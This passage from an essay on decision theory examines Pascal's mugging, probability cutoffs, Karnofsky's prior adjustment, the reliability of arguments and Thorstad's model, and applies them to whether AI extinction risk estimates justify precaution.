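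Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a better version, which groups outcomes by how good they are. An outcome matters only as a tiebreaker if the chance of doing at least as well, or the chance of doing at least as badly, is below the cutoff. This solves the problem of detail, but the cutoff still produces sudden jumps, which violate the continuity axiom. Suppose a government uses a cutoff of 0.01% and considers only extinction. It would treat lowering the risk from 0.011% to 0.009% as removing the whole danger, but a further reduction to zero would matter only as a tiebreaker.

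Small risks also add up. If 1,000 companies each create an independent 0.005% risk of extinction, each risk falls below the government's cutoff, but the combined risk is almost 5%. The government can avoid overlooking this by applying the cutoff to the combined risk, provided it has some principle for deciding which risks to combine.

Nick Smith defends cutoffs on the grounds that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so a reasonable theory must let them treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would then apply to the cutoff. If people may ignore any probability below a cutoff ε, they may also ignore one slightly above it, and by repeating the step they could ignore every probability. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that the distant future can matter greatly even if we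 discount small probabilities.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to the estimates people put into the formula. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that people should combine a rough estimate of how much good something does with a prior for how much good such things usually do.

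If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the combination has a simple formula. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x with an error of standard deviation t. The adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

This is an average of m and x, weighted toward the more precise number. Suppose projects of some kind typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1.

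| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

A modest estimate with good evidence now ranks above an enormous one with poor evidence. When the error in an estimate grows in proportion to its size, as it does for a mugger who can promise anything, larger claims eventually count for less.

The adjustment also helps with the optimizer's curse, which Coverage Critic (2019) discusses. Someone who picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. If 100 projects each do exactly 1 unit of good and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking project will seem to do about 3.5 units.

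However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 practically rules out a project that does 100 units of good. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 does 1,000 units of good and the rest do 1. If an estimate of 1,000 is ten times as likely for an exceptional project as for an ordinary one, the adjusted value is about 11, not 1.001. People who compare charities may have enough records to choose between these priors, but nobody has a record of how much good attempts to prevent extinction usually do.

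Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and objects to the idea that someone should simply act on her probability once she has adjusted it. It recommends more hesitation when the reasoning behind the probability is less reliable. An expected utility maximiser would hesitate only if she could learn more by waiting, or if the adjustment had been too small.

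### When the argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that a very low probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in 10 million, which is 100 times the risk they calculated. Making the original calculation more precise would not change this, so the physicists would do better to have somebody else check the argument. An error of this kind occurred in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected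 force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

The formula makes it difficult to justify extreme confidence that AI is safe. Someone might think AI systems can't have goals, but put the risk of extinction at 10% if she is wrong. Her overall risk estimate can be as low as one in a million only if her chance of being wrong is at most 1 in 100,000, and few people have a good enough record on philosophical questions to justify that confidence.

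The same reasoning applies to confident predictions of catastrophe. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 90%, and the chance of survival rises almost a hundredfold, from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

P(X | not-A), the probability of the disaster if the argument ruling it out is flawed, is the difficult number to estimate. A flawed argument that a disaster can't happen isn't evidence that it will, so this probability may also be tiny if there was never any reason to expect the disaster. Someone who gave a 1% chance to every disaster that nobody had properly ruled out would end up worrying about far too many.

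### Whether AI risk is a mugging

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes much higher. The medians in the surveys and panels discussed earlier often fall between 1% and 10%. These probabilities aren't tiny, and even at 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives, counting only people now alive. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society, but they object to the number's reliability rather than its size. Anyone who dismisses the subject as a Pascal's mugging therefore has to show that the probability is minute.

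At a 0.01% risk of extinction, whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost. The expected loss is still 800,000 lives. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk would be worth $1,000 to each American. That would justify a lot of testing, but not giving up the benefits of AI. A person would oppose the earlier project, which would save 200 million lives if it didn't kill everyone, only if she thought extinction at least 250 times as bad as the deaths alone. Her case would therefore rest almost entirely on future generations.

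The chance that one person will make a difference is smaller still. In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced an institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise it, although he is less worried than Tsimerman. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If 1,000 mathematicians contributed equally to that reduction, each would lower the probability by one in a million and save 8,000 lives in expectation. Someone who lowered it by only one in a billion would still save eight in expectation.

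EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such causes to voting. Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 100 million people $100 better off. Her vote is then worth $1,000 to other people on average, and hardly anyone would call her a fanatic for casting it. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that a small individual chance is a reason to do nothing, because voters who all reasoned that way would stay at home. It is a weaker defence of the probability estimates themselves, because pollsters can estimate how close an election will be, while a researcher's one in a billion is a guess. She also may not know whether her work will do good or harm.

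### Thorstad's argument

The calculations with future lives assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will probably last a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think the risk of extinction is high often can't assume this. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has value v. The expected value of the future is

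v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

Removing all the risk in the present century raises the expected value of the future from v/r − v to v/r. The gain is v, the value of one century, whatever the risk per century, r. If r is 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries, and removing the present century's risk makes it five. If r is 1%, the expected number of centuries rises from 99 to 100.

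In this model, the same reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth one century if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only 1/200 of a century if it is 20%, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. So someone who thinks the risk is high in every century can't also claim that preventing one disaster saves quadrillions of lives.

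The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.01% per century afterwards, perhaps because people will have learned to build safe AI, removing the present risk is worth 2,000 centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. But a person who gives it only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% every century, should still value removing the present risk at about 21 centuries, 20 of them from the possibility she thinks unlikely. This is far from a Pascal's mugging, but it shows how easily an unlikely optimistic case can dominate the calculation. Thorstad's argument also doesn't change the 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

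### Whether extinction makes any cost tolerable

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once human extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side becomes tolerable. The severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and the article argues that the case should rest on probability.

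The complaint that expected utility can justify almost any sacrifice to reduce a small risk of extinction is justified against people who count 650 quadrillion future lives. By their reasoning, they should accept the deaths of 6 billion people to lower the risk by one in 100 million. The complaint is wrong about people who count only those now alive, because they should accept at most 80 million deaths to remove a 1% risk.

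Both choices can also carry a risk of extinction. A long pause in AI development might prevent a disaster caused by AI, but it might also delay technology that would stop an engineered plague. If the only question is which choice makes extinction less likely, the size of the future multiplies both risks equally and cancels out. The choice then depends on the probabilities, as the article recommends, although they may be very hard to estimate.

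The article's example of good practice is the work of Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others, who from 1942 examined whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. The article concludes that people who warn of an AI catastrophe need extraordinary evidence. But the physicists took the danger seriously without waiting for evidence that the atmosphere would ignite, and before the test they sought and obtained evidence that it wouldn't. AI companies have no comparable calculation, so the example seems to support requiring at least as much evidence from the people who want to go ahead as from the people who warn them.
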